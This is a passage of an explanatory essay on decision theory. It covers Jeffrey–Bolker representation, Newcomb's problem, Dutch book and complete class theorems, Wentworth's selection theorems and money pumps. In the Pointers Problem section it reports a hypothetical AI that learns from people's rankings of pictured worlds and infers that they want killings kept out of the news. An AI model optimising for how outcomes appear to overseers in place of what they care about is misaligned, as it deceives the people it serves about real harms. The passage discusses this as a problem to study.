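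Savage needed a similar axiom, that the choice of event to bet on mustn't depend on the prize. Broome finds both axioms unsatisfactory, because the only explanation of why they should hold already assumes expected utility. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Preferences that satisfy averaging but not impartiality still have a mathematical description, though it doesn't separate into a credence and a utility.

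If an agent's preferences satisfy all these conditions, there is a probability function P and a second function V such that the agent prefers whichever of two propositions has the higher ratio V/P. This ratio is the proposition's utility, so V is the product of credence and utility. Like P, V adds up over incompatible propositions, but it can be negative.

### Credence and utility change together

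Bolker's theorem leaves the credences partly undetermined. To see how, we set the zero point of utility at a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "the egg is good or it isn't". For the cook this means subtracting 8.25 from every utility. We can then choose a constant c and define a new credence and a new utility:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cU(A))

U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + cU(A))

As long as 1 + cU(A) is positive for every proposition, the new pair ranks all propositions exactly as the old pair did. With c = 0.1, the cook's numbers change as follows:

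| Proposition | Old credence | Old utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The egg is good | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.945 | 0.48 |
| The egg is rotten | 0.10 | −4.50 | 0.055 | −8.18 |
| The cook uses the bowl | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| The cook uses the saucer | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| The cook throws the egg away | 0.25 | −2.05 | 0.20 | −2.58 |

The credence in a rotten egg falls by almost half, and its utility becomes more negative by enough to keep the product of the two the same. The product is also unchanged in every other row.

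The new numbers also make the cook's choice evidence about the egg. On the old numbers, the credence in a good egg is 0.9 whichever act the cook performs, but on the new ones it is about 0.98 if the cook uses the bowl and 0.88 if the cook throws the egg away. The order of propositions by probability can change too. The cook doesn't care how a coin lands, so the credence of four heads in a row stays at 0.0625. Four heads in a row is therefore less likely than a rotten egg on the old numbers and more likely on the new ones. Such a reversal must occur somewhere, because two probability functions that put all the propositions in the same order are the same function, as Steele and Stefánsson (2025) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory*.

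Savage's theorem gives a unique credence because it starts with more information, including preferences among acts that nobody can perform. *probability is real and value is complex* defends the looser result as more realistic, since it requires only preferences that relate to the agent's current beliefs. That defence is reasonable in the omelette example but less satisfying in the example of Mrs Smith, who wanted to learn her husband's credence that she would survive. Rescaling changes a credence most when the agent cares most about the proposition.

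There are two ways to make the credences unique. The first is to assume that the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, in which case c must be zero. Savage's theory can't allow such utilities, because an agent could combine better and better prizes into a gamble with infinite utility. Jeffrey's theory can, because the agent isn't free to give the prizes whatever probabilities it likes. But Broome says it isn't clear what feature of an agent's preferences would make its utilities unlimited.

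Joyce starts with two rankings of propositions, one by how much the agent prefers them and one by how likely it finds them. His theorem then gives a unique credence function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. This abandons the aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone, but Joyce considers that aim misguided.

### The windscreen

Jeffrey's theory also prevents an error that is easy to make with a decision table. In an example usually credited to Joyce, a driver parks in a rough part of town, and a man offers to "protect" the car for $10. If the driver refuses, someone will probably smash the windscreen, which costs $400 to replace.

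| Act | Windscreen broken | Windscreen unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | lose $410 | lose $10 |
| Refuse | lose $400 | lose nothing |

If the chance of a broken windscreen is 0.01 when the driver pays and 0.9 when the driver refuses, the expected loss is $10 + 0.01 × $400 = $14 for paying and 0.9 × $400 = $360 for refusing. Paying therefore has the lower expected loss, even though refusing is $10 cheaper in both columns and so appears to dominate.

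The mistake is to treat "broken" and "unbroken" as states of nature, even though the driver's act affects which one comes true. Savage's theory doesn't apply to this table, so it doesn't recommend refusing. But a driver who applies it anyway, with one credence for each column, will refuse whatever those credences are.

Jeffrey's rule weights each result by its credence given the act, so it gives $14 and $360 using the same two columns. It would give the same answers with any other set of columns, as long as the credences were consistent. The driver doesn't have to find suitable states before calculating.

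Causal decision theorists still require that states not depend on acts, but their states are hypotheses about what would happen under each act, much like Schipper's lists of results. If paying never causes damage, the credences below agree with the ones already given.

| | Breaks either way | Breaks only if driver refuses | Breaks only if driver pays | Never breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.10 |
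| Pay | lose $410 | lose $10 | lose $410 | lose $10 |
| Refuse | lose $400 | lose $400 | lose nothing | lose nothing |

Refusing no longer dominates, because paying saves $390 if the windscreen breaks only when the driver refuses. The expected losses are again $14 and $360. Joyce (2009) calls these states dependency hypotheses in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. An act's utility is the average of its utilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the credence in that hypothesis.

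Causal decision theory needs a representation theorem too. Allan Gibbard used Savage's and added two conditions. The agent must be certain what each act would lead to in each state, in every respect it cares about, and certain that its act doesn't affect which state it is in. Joyce objects that this approach inherits Savage's constant acts. He also rejects Brad Armendt's version, which relies on a theorem by Peter Fishburn. That theorem requires acts that could make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace.

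Joyce therefore builds on Bolker's theorem, which doesn't need such acts. He extends it to credences and preferences under a supposition. The result is Jeffrey's theory if supposing an act means treating it as a fact the agent has learned, and causal decision theory if it means considering what the act would bring about. Both theories then have a representation theorem, so having one is not a reason to choose either over the other.

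### Newcomb's problem

Both theories tell the driver to pay. They disagree when an act is evidence about something it can't affect, as in a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

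For an agent that values only money, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking only the closed box and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theorists answer that the money is already in the box or it isn't. They count "full" and "empty" as proper states because the agent can't change them now, and taking both boxes gives $1,000 more in either state. The table for this problem looks like the driver's first table, but here causal theorists accept the dominance argument. The windscreen example therefore shows that dominance needs some restriction, but not whether the states must be evidentially independent of the act or only causally independent of it.

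Broome describes an economic case with the same structure. A government is deciding whether to expand the money supply, and the public usually predicts its choice correctly. If the public expects no expansion, expanding creates jobs and holding steady changes nothing. If the public expects expansion, expanding causes inflation and holding steady causes a depression. Expanding is better in both cases, but it is also a sign that the public expected it. Broome allows that causal theorists may be right about what the government should do, but he thinks Jeffrey's theory is better as a theory of value, because learning that the government will hold steady would still be better news than learning that it will expand.

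### Credences about one's own choice

In Jeffrey's theory, the cook has a credence of 0.5 in using the bowl while still deciding. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent has no credences about the options it is choosing between, which Levi summed up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One of their arguments is that an agent's bets on its own acts don't reveal its credences in those acts. Suppose the cook is about to use the bowl, worth 9.0, when someone offers a bet that yields 1 unit of utility if the cook uses the saucer, worth 8.8. The cook can accept, use the saucer and get 9.8, so the bet is worth up to 0.8. A similar bet on the bowl is worth a full unit, because the cook can use the bowl as planned. If these values were credences, the cook's credences in using the saucer and the bowl would be 0.8 and 1, which add up to more than 1. The bets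 show only which acts the cook would perform to win them.

This is a good reason not to measure such credences with bets, but Mr Smith also had a credence that his bets didn't reveal. The cook may know from long experience that the egg usually goes in the bowl, and a friend could ask how likely that is this time.

Joyce and others hold that agents can have credences about their own acts and that these credences can matter, even in causal decision theory. If an agent in Newcomb's problem has credence 0.5 that it will take only the closed box, it should have credence 0.5 that the box is full. If it leans towards taking both boxes and its credence that it will take only the closed box drops to 0.2, its credence that the box is full should drop to about 0.21. This change doesn't affect which option is best in Newcomb's problem, but it can in other problems, where the best act depends on what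 someone has predicted.

The cook's credences in the acts make no difference when comparing those acts. The bowl is worth 9.0 whether the cook has credence 0.5 or 0.1 in using it, because the rule averages only over the ways of using the bowl. The credences affect the value of propositions that combine acts. "The cook uses the bowl or the saucer" is worth (0.5 × 9.0 + 0.25 × 8.8)/0.75, or about 8.93. But a cook who learned that throwing the egg away was no longer possible, and was free to choose between the other two acts, would use the bowl and get 9.0. Under the averaging rule, the cook's choice is something to predict, like the weather, rather than something to decide. Someone who agrees with Levi and Spohn can still use Jeffrey's formula to compare acts, but can't accept Bolker's theorem as it stands, because its propositions include these combinations.

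Certainty about an act causes a further problem, which Joyce traces to Spohn among others. Once the cook is certain of using the bowl, that act has the same utility as "the egg is good or it isn't", so the cook no longer seems to prefer it to the status quo. Jeffrey replied that we should compare utilities before and after the decision. The utility of the cook's situation rose from 8.25 before the decision to 9.0 after it.

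But the cook should still be able to say that using the saucer would have been better than throwing the egg away. Both acts now have zero credence, so the averaging rule would divide by zero. Joyce solves this with a more general kind of probability function, which gives credences conditional on propositions that have zero credence.

### Demski's case for valuing events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to criticise a view he calls reductive utility, which he considers common among people who think about rational agents. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, an agent's utility function assigns a number to each world, and a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

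Demski's first complaint is that if worlds consist of facts about quarks but the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to compute beauty from an arrangement of quarks. He prefers to start with whatever the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs are as basic as quarks. The agent assigns utility to events, by which he means propositions, and it needn't have any complete worlds in mind.

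The other complaint is that some simple preferences aren't computable. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and 0 on every other day. A program that computes the agent's utility should output −10 for the string of all zeros. But it can read only a finite number of digits before it gives an output, say a million. It must then also output −10 for a string whose first 1 comes after two million zeros, where the correct output is 10.

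An agent that values events can avoid this calculation. Let it start with credence 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. Each day without a press, it updates its credence that it will ever press the button, and the utility of its situation follows:

| Days without a press | Credence that it will ever press | Utility |
|---|---|---|
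| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Pressing the button now is worth 10, so this agent presses it at once. Demski doesn't claim to have solved the deeper puzzle about procrastination that he took the example from. His preferred approach goes beyond Jeffrey and Bolker to logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims with limited computing power. He warns that if delay had a real benefit, an agent of this kind could put off pressing the button forever while coherently believing that it would press it one day. He considers this a possible AI alignment problem.

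One reader objected in the comments that the values of events aren't always easy to compute either. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. The agent can work out what happens on any given day for any given program, but no method can compute the probability that it ever presses the button. The same reader agreed that the contents of worlds are a real problem, but thought Demski had only hinted at a solution, since he hadn't explained what language the propositions are in or how observations change their values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) address a related gap by extending Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to agents that refine their values, and they prove a theorem about the benefit of doing so.

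Another reader argued that utility functions are at least as general as values assigned to events, and that the button example depends on a bad choice of worlds. If the only outcomes are "pressed at some point" and "never pressed", the utility function has two inputs and is easy to compute. Demski answered that two worlds are too few to represent what the agent sees from day to day. That is a problem if credence and utility must share the same worlds, but Savage's framework lets the states include the daily details and the outcomes leave them out. The credence that the agent will ever press the button is then the hard part to compute, but Demski's agent needs it too.

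With a credence and a utility function over worlds, it is easy to define the value of an event as the expected utility given that the event happens. Bolker treats this as the standard example of preferences that satisfy averaging. Demski had heard that a utility function over worlds can also be derived from values for events, by a method that shows the function exists without giving a way to calculate it, but he hadn't found the construction. He still claims that an agent could have computable values for events even though no computable function over worlds matches them.

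For agents that satisfy Bolker's axioms, we can use standard mathematics to treat each largest possible consistent collection of propositions as a world and find a utility function over these worlds whose averages match the agent's values. So the objection is right that dropping worlds doesn't allow any new preferences in Bolker's setting. But because the propositions are atomless, each of these worlds has zero credence, so we could change the function's value at any one of them without changing the agent's preferences.

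Demski conceded in the comments that he had argued against one particular view that includes utility functions, not against utility functions in general. Like Rabin's argument against final wealth, his argument counts against a combination of assumptions. Someone can keep computable utility and the preference about the button by dropping the assumption that outcomes are complete histories.

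## De Finetti and Wald: credence derived from bets and losses already valued

Savage and Bolker derived both credence and utility from an agent's preferences. Earlier, the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Abraham Wald had assumed that gains and losses already had numerical values, and derived only probabilities. Their theorems do, however, include the penalty that representation theorems lack.

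### Two tickets on the weather

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and an agent thinks 60 cents is a fair price for it, meaning the agent would buy or sell any number of these tickets at that price. De Finetti identified the agent's credence in rain with this price, so the credence is 0.6.

Suppose the agent also puts a price of 60 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so the agent gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both prices were 40 cents, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents, and the agent would have to pay out $1, again losing 20 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

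The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that if an agent's prices violate any of the three basic rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side.

- No probability is below zero. An agent with a negative price for rain would pay someone to take a ticket that might cost the agent another dollar.
- A proposition that must be true has probability 1. An agent that prices "it rains or it doesn't" at 90 cents will sell for 90 cents a ticket that always costs it $1.
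- If two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose it can't both rain and snow, and the agent prices rain at 30 cents, snow at 20 cents and "rain or snow" at 60 cents. It will buy the last ticket and sell the other two. The payouts cancel out, and the agent has paid 60 cents and received 50.

In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey these rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Suppose the prices are 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, and the agent buys n tickets on rain and m on no rain, where a negative number means selling. It gains 0.4(n − m) dollars if it rains and 0.6(m − n) if it doesn't, so if it loses money in one case, it makes money in the other.

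The theorem doesn't determine the agent's price for rain. Prices of 0.01 for rain and 0.99 for no rain avoid a guaranteed loss as well as any other coherent pair, even if it is already raining.

### What the bets have to be like

The loss occurs only if someone places the bets and someone later settles them, so it must be possible to find out whether it rained. Delay matters too, because the seller of a ticket can use the money until the result is known and may set a different price for selling than for buying.

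The list of possibilities also affects what counts as a sure loss. Suppose someone doesn't know that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and offers to sell for 90 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. A bookmaker who buys the ticket is certain to gain 10 cents, because the theorem is true in every possible situation. But the seller doesn't know this, and a credence of 0.9 may be a sensible response to what they do know. Whether they have broken the rules of probability depends on whether those rules require certainty about every necessary truth or only about simpler ones like "it rains or it doesn't".

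The stakes must have linear value, meaning each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the one before. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets for the chance to win enough for a newspaper, but not both, because they could end up walking home. The argument about rain and snow works only if the agent accepts several bets together, so it fails for this person. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but Frank Ramsey, who had mentioned the Dutch book idea in passing in 1926, had already noticed that people may not bother with trivial amounts. The bets could instead pay in units of utility, but then the argument presupposes a utility scale.

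A dollar must also be worth the same whether or not the event happens, which wasn't true for the husband of the woman facing surgery.

Finally, the bet must not affect whether the event happens. Someone who would win a fortune if their kitchen caught fire has a reason to be careless with the stove. The bets on the cook's own choice had a similar problem. The cook would never have paid more than 1 for both together, even though their separate values add up to 1.8, which seems to allow a Dutch book.

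### What a sure loss proves

An agent that prices both weather tickets at 60 cents can avoid losing money by refusing to bet. It might also profit, since it is equally willing to sell the pair for $1.20, which would earn it 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek called this a "Czech book" and argued that if a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the rules of probability, a possible sure gain is an equally good reason to break them.

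Hájek's own solution was to consider every bet that the agent finds fair or better. An agent that prices the two tickets at 60 and 40 cents would also buy them for 50 and 30, for a sure gain of 20 cents. Every agent will therefore accept some bets that guarantee a gain, but only agents that break the rules will accept bets that guarantee a loss.

This still doesn't show that anyone will lose. On a better interpretation, which many philosophers find in Ramsey, the bookmaker only exposes a mistake in how the agent values things. The two weather tickets together always pay $1, but the agent values them at $1.20.

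But the mistake is in the prices, so the argument needs a premise connecting them to the agent's beliefs. The philosopher Brian Hedden pointed out that the usual premise already assumes part of the conclusion. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and values a ticket that costs q dollars and pays $1 if it rains. It multiplies both the gain of 1 − q and the loss of q by 0.6, and finds the ticket fair at 50 cents. It also prices the ticket on no rain at 50 cents, so the bookmaker can't exploit it with these two tickets. To get a price of 60 cents, we have to assume that the agent gives the loss a weight of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, although its credence in no rain is 0.6.

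### Wald's decision rules

Wald's theorem comes from statistics, where people have to act on limited data. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, define the terms:

- The parameter is the unknown fact, and each of its possible values is a state of nature.
- The loss is a number for each combination of a state and an action, and smaller losses are better.
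- A decision rule determines what to do after each possible observation, so it is a policy.
- The risk of a rule in a given state is its average loss there, taken over the observations that might occur in that state.

Suppose a patient has either illness A or illness B. The right treatment leads to one day in bed and the wrong treatment to four, and we count each day as a loss of 1. A test identifies the illness correctly two times in three, whichever illness it is. With two treatments and two test results, the doctor has four possible rules for choosing a treatment based on the result.

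| Rule | Risk if the illness is A | Risk if the illness is B |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat for A | 1 | 4 |
| Follow the test | 2 | 2 |
| Always treat for B | 4 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of what the test indicates | 3 | 3 |

The risk of following the test is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 in either state. Doing the opposite has a risk of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 4 = 3, so following the test dominates it. The first three rules are admissible, meaning that no other rule dominates them.

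Now suppose that before seeing the test result, the doctor has credence p, called the prior, that the illness is A. The average risks of the four rules are then 4 − 3p, 2, 1 + 3p and 3, so the last rule is not best for any prior. Following the test is best when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. The doctor should always treat for A if p is above 2/3, and always for B if it is below 1/3.

Updating on the test result gives the same answer. If the doctor's prior for A is 0.8 and the test indicates B, the credence in A falls only to 2/3, so the doctor should still treat for A. With a prior of 0.5 it falls to 1/3, so the doctor should treat for B.

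The complete class theorem generalises this pattern. Shaw's lecture slides *Statistical Inference* (2019) state that, in the finite case, a rule is admissible if and only if it has the lowest average risk for some prior that gives every state a probability above zero. The probabilities must all be above zero because a doctor who was certain of illness A wouldn't care how badly a rule did against B. A rule with risks of 1 and 5 would then look as good as "always treat for A", which dominates it.

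### Why some prior always fits

We can plot each rule as a point on a graph, with its risk for A on the horizontal axis and its risk for B on the vertical. A doctor can also choose between rules at random. Tossing a coin between "always treat for A" and "follow the test" gives a risk of 1.5 for A and 3 for B, halfway between the two points. With all such mixtures included, the rules fill a region with no dents or holes.

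An admissible rule must lie on the lower left edge of this region. Otherwise, moving down or to the left would give a better rule. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge with the whole region on one side, as *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains for any number of states. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two risks, which are the prior. "Follow the test" is at a corner, where many lines fit, so it is compatible with a range of priors. The half-and-half mixture is on a straight part of the edge, where only one line fits, and the prior is exactly 2/3.

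The theorem can fail if random choice isn't allowed. Suppose the doctor has no test but has a third drug that leads to 2.6 days in bed with either illness. Neither of the two fixed treatments dominates the third drug. But at every prior, one of the two has an average risk of 2.5 or less, so no prior makes the third drug best. A coin toss between the two fixed treatments has a risk of 2.5 in both states, so it dominates the third drug.

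Infinite problems need further conditions. Suppose a statistician measures a quantity once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Using the measurement x as the estimate is admissible. A Bayesian with a normally distributed prior of variance 99 would estimate 0.99x plus 0.01 times the prior's mean. A wider prior brings the estimate closer to x, but no prior gives x exactly. That would take a uniform distribution over the whole number line, whose total probability would be infinite rather than 1.

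Duanmu and Roy describe several ways to restore the connection. If the set of states is compact (for a range of numbers, bounded and including its endpoints) and risks vary continuously with the state, then every admissible rule is optimal for some prior. Under other conditions, admissible rules are only limits of optimal rules, and such a limit may be dominated. The statistician Charles Stein showed that this happens when someone estimates three or more quantities at once and uses each measurement as the estimate. Duanmu and Roy's own solution allows priors with infinitely small probabilities.

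There may also be no admissible rule. In one of Duanmu and Roy's examples, the statistician can choose any loss greater than 0 and at most 1. Half of any such loss is also available, so there is always a better choice.

### A prior that fits, and a belief

A doctor who follows the test behaves as if their prior for illness A were between 1/3 and 2/3. The doctor may have a credence of 0.4, or may have none and be following hospital policy. Someone who wants to minimise the worst risk would also follow the test, because its worst risk is 2 and the other rules have worst risks of 3 or 4. *On Experiments* (2025) describes choosing an admissible rule as equivalent to choosing a prior and minimising the average risk under it. The two methods do select the same rules, but someone can use a rule without having the matching prior.

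The range of priors also depends on the losses we assumed. If a day in bed with illness B is twice as bad as a day in bed with A, the risks in the last column double. The same three rules remain admissible, because doubling a column doesn't change the order of the numbers in it. But following the test is now best for priors between 1/2 and 4/5. Dominance compares rules only within each state, so it can't determine how losses in different states compare. Someone has to supply that comparison before the theorem can produce a prior.

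The losses must also be numbers that can be meaningfully averaged, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides such numbers. Wald's theorem therefore assumes that the agent can rank all its options, an assumption that *There are no coherence theorems* points out in results of this kind.

### Outcomes that nobody can bet on

De Finetti's theorem requires outcomes that someone can pay out. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) was surprised that economists and AI researchers paid so little attention to this requirement. He claimed that the usually cited coherence theorems support utility functions only over outcomes the agent can bet on. Yet researchers routinely assign utility to complete world-states that nobody can observe, to histories, or to the states of a Markov decision process, a model in which each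 action moves an agent from one state to another with certain probabilities.

Wentworth doesn't think these researchers were wrong to do so. He thinks the theorems are a poor match for real agents. People care about things like trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. He calls these latent variables, meaning hidden quantities in a person's model of the world, and argues that we can't bet on them directly even in principle. For example, if a bet on whether a stranger is happy is settled by asking her, it is a bet on what she will say.

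*The Pointers Problem*, another of Wentworth's posts, develops this view. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and never find out. They want the friend to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe it. If they can't affect the friend, it may be impossible to infer this wish from their choices. Some of the hidden variables people care about may not correspond to anything real. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy.

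The post applies this to an AI system that learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People would rank a world low if its news reports showed mass graves, but they wouldn't notice killings that never reached the news. The system might conclude that people want killings kept out of sight. It would have learned about people's estimates of how good each world is, but they care about the world itself.

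This is a convincing account of human values, but Wentworth's claim about the theorems is too broad. It applies to de Finetti, whose bookmaker has to collect the money, but not to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose outcomes can be anything the agent has preferences about. Wald's theorem doesn't require observable outcomes either. The statistician's loss depends on the true value of the quantity, and the theorem holds even if nobody ever learns that value. But Wald could include hidden facts only because he took the losses as given. Wentworth is right that we can't discover someone's utilities over hidden variables from the bets they actually make.

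### Harris's objection

In the comments, Edouard Harris objected that an agent doesn't need to be able to bet on every detail of the world. He argued that we can still model its options as lotteries over complete descriptions of the world and apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so he asked what the blind spot was.

Wentworth replied that the probabilities in those lotteries have to come from somewhere other than the theorem, and needn't be the agent's own. Harris suggested that the complaint was about people who cite a coherence theorem to justify one particular model of an agent, with particular probabilities, and Wentworth agreed. As an example, he wants to know in what sense an *E. coli* bacterium approximately maximises expected utility and a rock doesn't. If the modeller can choose the bacterium's probabilities and utilities freely, the description may be trivially true.

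This reply is correct about probability, which von Neumann and Morgenstern never claimed to derive. But Wentworth's original claim was about what utility can range over, and on that point Harris's objection succeeds.

Harris wondered whether symmetry could supply the probabilities, as when we give each face of a die the same chance. He noted that the symmetry would be a fact about the particular problem, so it wouldn't come from the theorem either. Wentworth accepted this example but offered the probabilities implied by stock option prices as a more typical one.

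### Probabilities from option prices

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a certain date. Suppose the share price on that date will be a whole number of dollars, and that options to buy at $99, $100 and $101 cost $2.60, $2.00 and $1.50. A trader buys one option at $99 and one at $101, and sells two at $100. If the share ends at $100, the $99 option is worth $1 and the others nothing. If it ends at any other price, the gains and losses cancel. At $102, for instance, the trader gains $3 on the $99 option and $1 on the $101 option, and loses $4 on the two sold.

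The combination is therefore a ticket that pays $1 if the share ends at exactly $100. It costs $2.60 + $1.50 − $4.00 = $0.10, so if we ignore interest, the market-implied probability of that price is 0.1. Options at other prices give a similar ticket for each possible result. Together these tickets pay exactly $1, so if they cost more or less than $1 in total, a trader could make a Dutch book against the market. Wentworth says that many coherence theorems derive probabilities in much the same way, using the trade-offs an agent accepts instead of market prices.

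But these prices combine beliefs with the value of money in each state. Suppose every investor has credence 0.1 in a stock market crash, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to them after a crash because they would be poorer. A ticket that pays $1 in a crash has a fair price of (0.1 × 2)/(0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18 cents. The opposite ticket costs about 82 cents. The two prices add up to $1, so nobody can make a Dutch book, but the market-implied probability of a crash is almost twice the investors' credence. Financial economists call such numbers risk-neutral probabilities, because they would be the investors' credences only if a dollar were worth the same to them in every state.

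Harris thought the method worked because traders earn more by pricing options correctly, and because markets have already selected traders who do. These are good reasons to expect the prices to reflect what investors know. But the difference between 10% and 18% remains, because an investor can reasonably pay 18 cents for a ticket that serves as insurance, paying out when the money is most useful.

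### Money as a measuring stick

The method also depends on everyone in the market wanting money. Wentworth argues that coherence theorems in general need something that works like money. Going round a cycle of three pizza toppings, as in the earlier money pump, is a loss only if the switches cost something, say $1 each.

He calls money a measuring stick of utility. Money can serve this purpose because having more of it is better, other things being equal, and because the amounts spent on separate trades add up. We can then say that an agent prefers mushroom to pepperoni if it will pay to switch from pepperoni to mushroom.

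This is Wentworth's answer to the objection that everything maximises some utility function. A rock, for example, maximises a function that gives the highest value to lying still. With a measuring stick, the claim that something maximises utility can turn out to be false. If someone pays $3 to trade through the three toppings and back to the first, either they have no utility function over toppings or they don't always prefer to have more money.

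To detect a cycle like this, we need to assume only that it is better to have a dollar than not. To infer a credence of 0.6 from a price of 60 cents, we need the much stronger assumption that every dollar in the bet matters equally, whatever the weather. In both cases the agent must want money only for what it can buy, a condition that a reader raised in the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth's introduction to his research programme. If someone enjoys handing the waiter a dollar each time they change their order, we can't count the $3 as a loss.

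A measuring stick is harder to find in unfamiliar surroundings. Wentworth imagines receiving a simulation of a world with strange physics and having to write a program that picks out the resources in it. Energy is a natural candidate in our world because it helps with many goals. But energy that an enemy controls may make an agent worse off, so the program has to know which part of the world is the agent before it can identify the agent's resources. This is a problem because Wentworth hoped to use resources to work out which parts of a physical world are agents.

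Even when value is measured in dollars, the result applies only to the outcomes the observer has listed. The person who paid $3 may have a utility function over the whole sequence of pizzas. Returning to the first topping after three changes would then be a different outcome from keeping it all along.

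## When two outcomes count as the same

Every money pump relies on a judgement about which outcomes count as the same. The axioms don't supply that judgement, and philosophers disagree about where it should come from.

### A pump in three trades

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes introduced the money pump in 1955 as an argument for transitivity. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb's feelings about each company depend on what he compares it with, so he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Suppose he owns Fiat shares, and a dealer called Don makes him three offers:

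1. Don offers Volkswagen shares for the Fiat shares and $1. Herb prefers Volkswagen to Fiat, so he accepts.
2. Don offers Renault shares for the Volkswagen shares and $1. Herb prefers Renault to Volkswagen, so he accepts.
3. Don offers Fiat shares for the Renault shares and $1. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, so he accepts.

Herb has his Fiat shares back and $3 less, and Don can start again.

This works only if some fee is small enough for Herb to pay at every step, and if Herb takes any offer he prefers to what he holds. If he settled for the first shares he found acceptable, as the economist Herbert Simon recommended in some situations, he would keep the Fiat shares and Don would earn nothing. Filipović cites a 2016 review of more than 100 studies of people violating the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had pumped them for money, though that may only show that people like Don are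 rare.

The argument also assumes that the Fiat shares Herb ends with are the same outcome as the ones he began with. Herb cares only about his return, which doesn't depend on how he got the shares, so the assumption is safe in his case.

### Maurice's holiday

It is less safe in an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice is deciding how to spend a holiday. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers home to Rome because cities bore him. But when he must choose between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't seem cowardly to him, since a trip to Rome is cultured.

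Maurice's preferences go round in a circle, just as Herb's do, but Maurice has an explanation that makes some sense. His explanation also suggests that "home" is really two outcomes. If we separate them, he can rank everything from best to worst:

1. Home, after turning down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, after turning down the mountains

This ranking agrees with all three of his choices and contains no cycle. A utility function with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 represents it.

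Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest picks one of two desserts, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. This cycle disappears if taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one counts as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the host an orange.

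Maurice's new ranking still doesn't protect him from Don. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays $10 to change it to a trip to Rome, and another $10 to cancel that and stay at home. Don then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third $10 to go. He ends up with the trip he started with and $30 less, although his preferences among the four outcomes are transitive.

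Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, and compares it to stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that Don has no secret knowledge and plays no trick, and that if the money pump has any practical importance, it should be in preventing trades like these. Both have a point. Maurice loses money because Don's last offer makes staying at home worse. He would have stopped at Rome if he had expected that offer, so his loss doesn't show that his preferences conflict. But he has transitive preferences over finely described outcomes and loses money anyway, so avoiding such losses can't be the reason for having those preferences.

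### Herb borrows the defence

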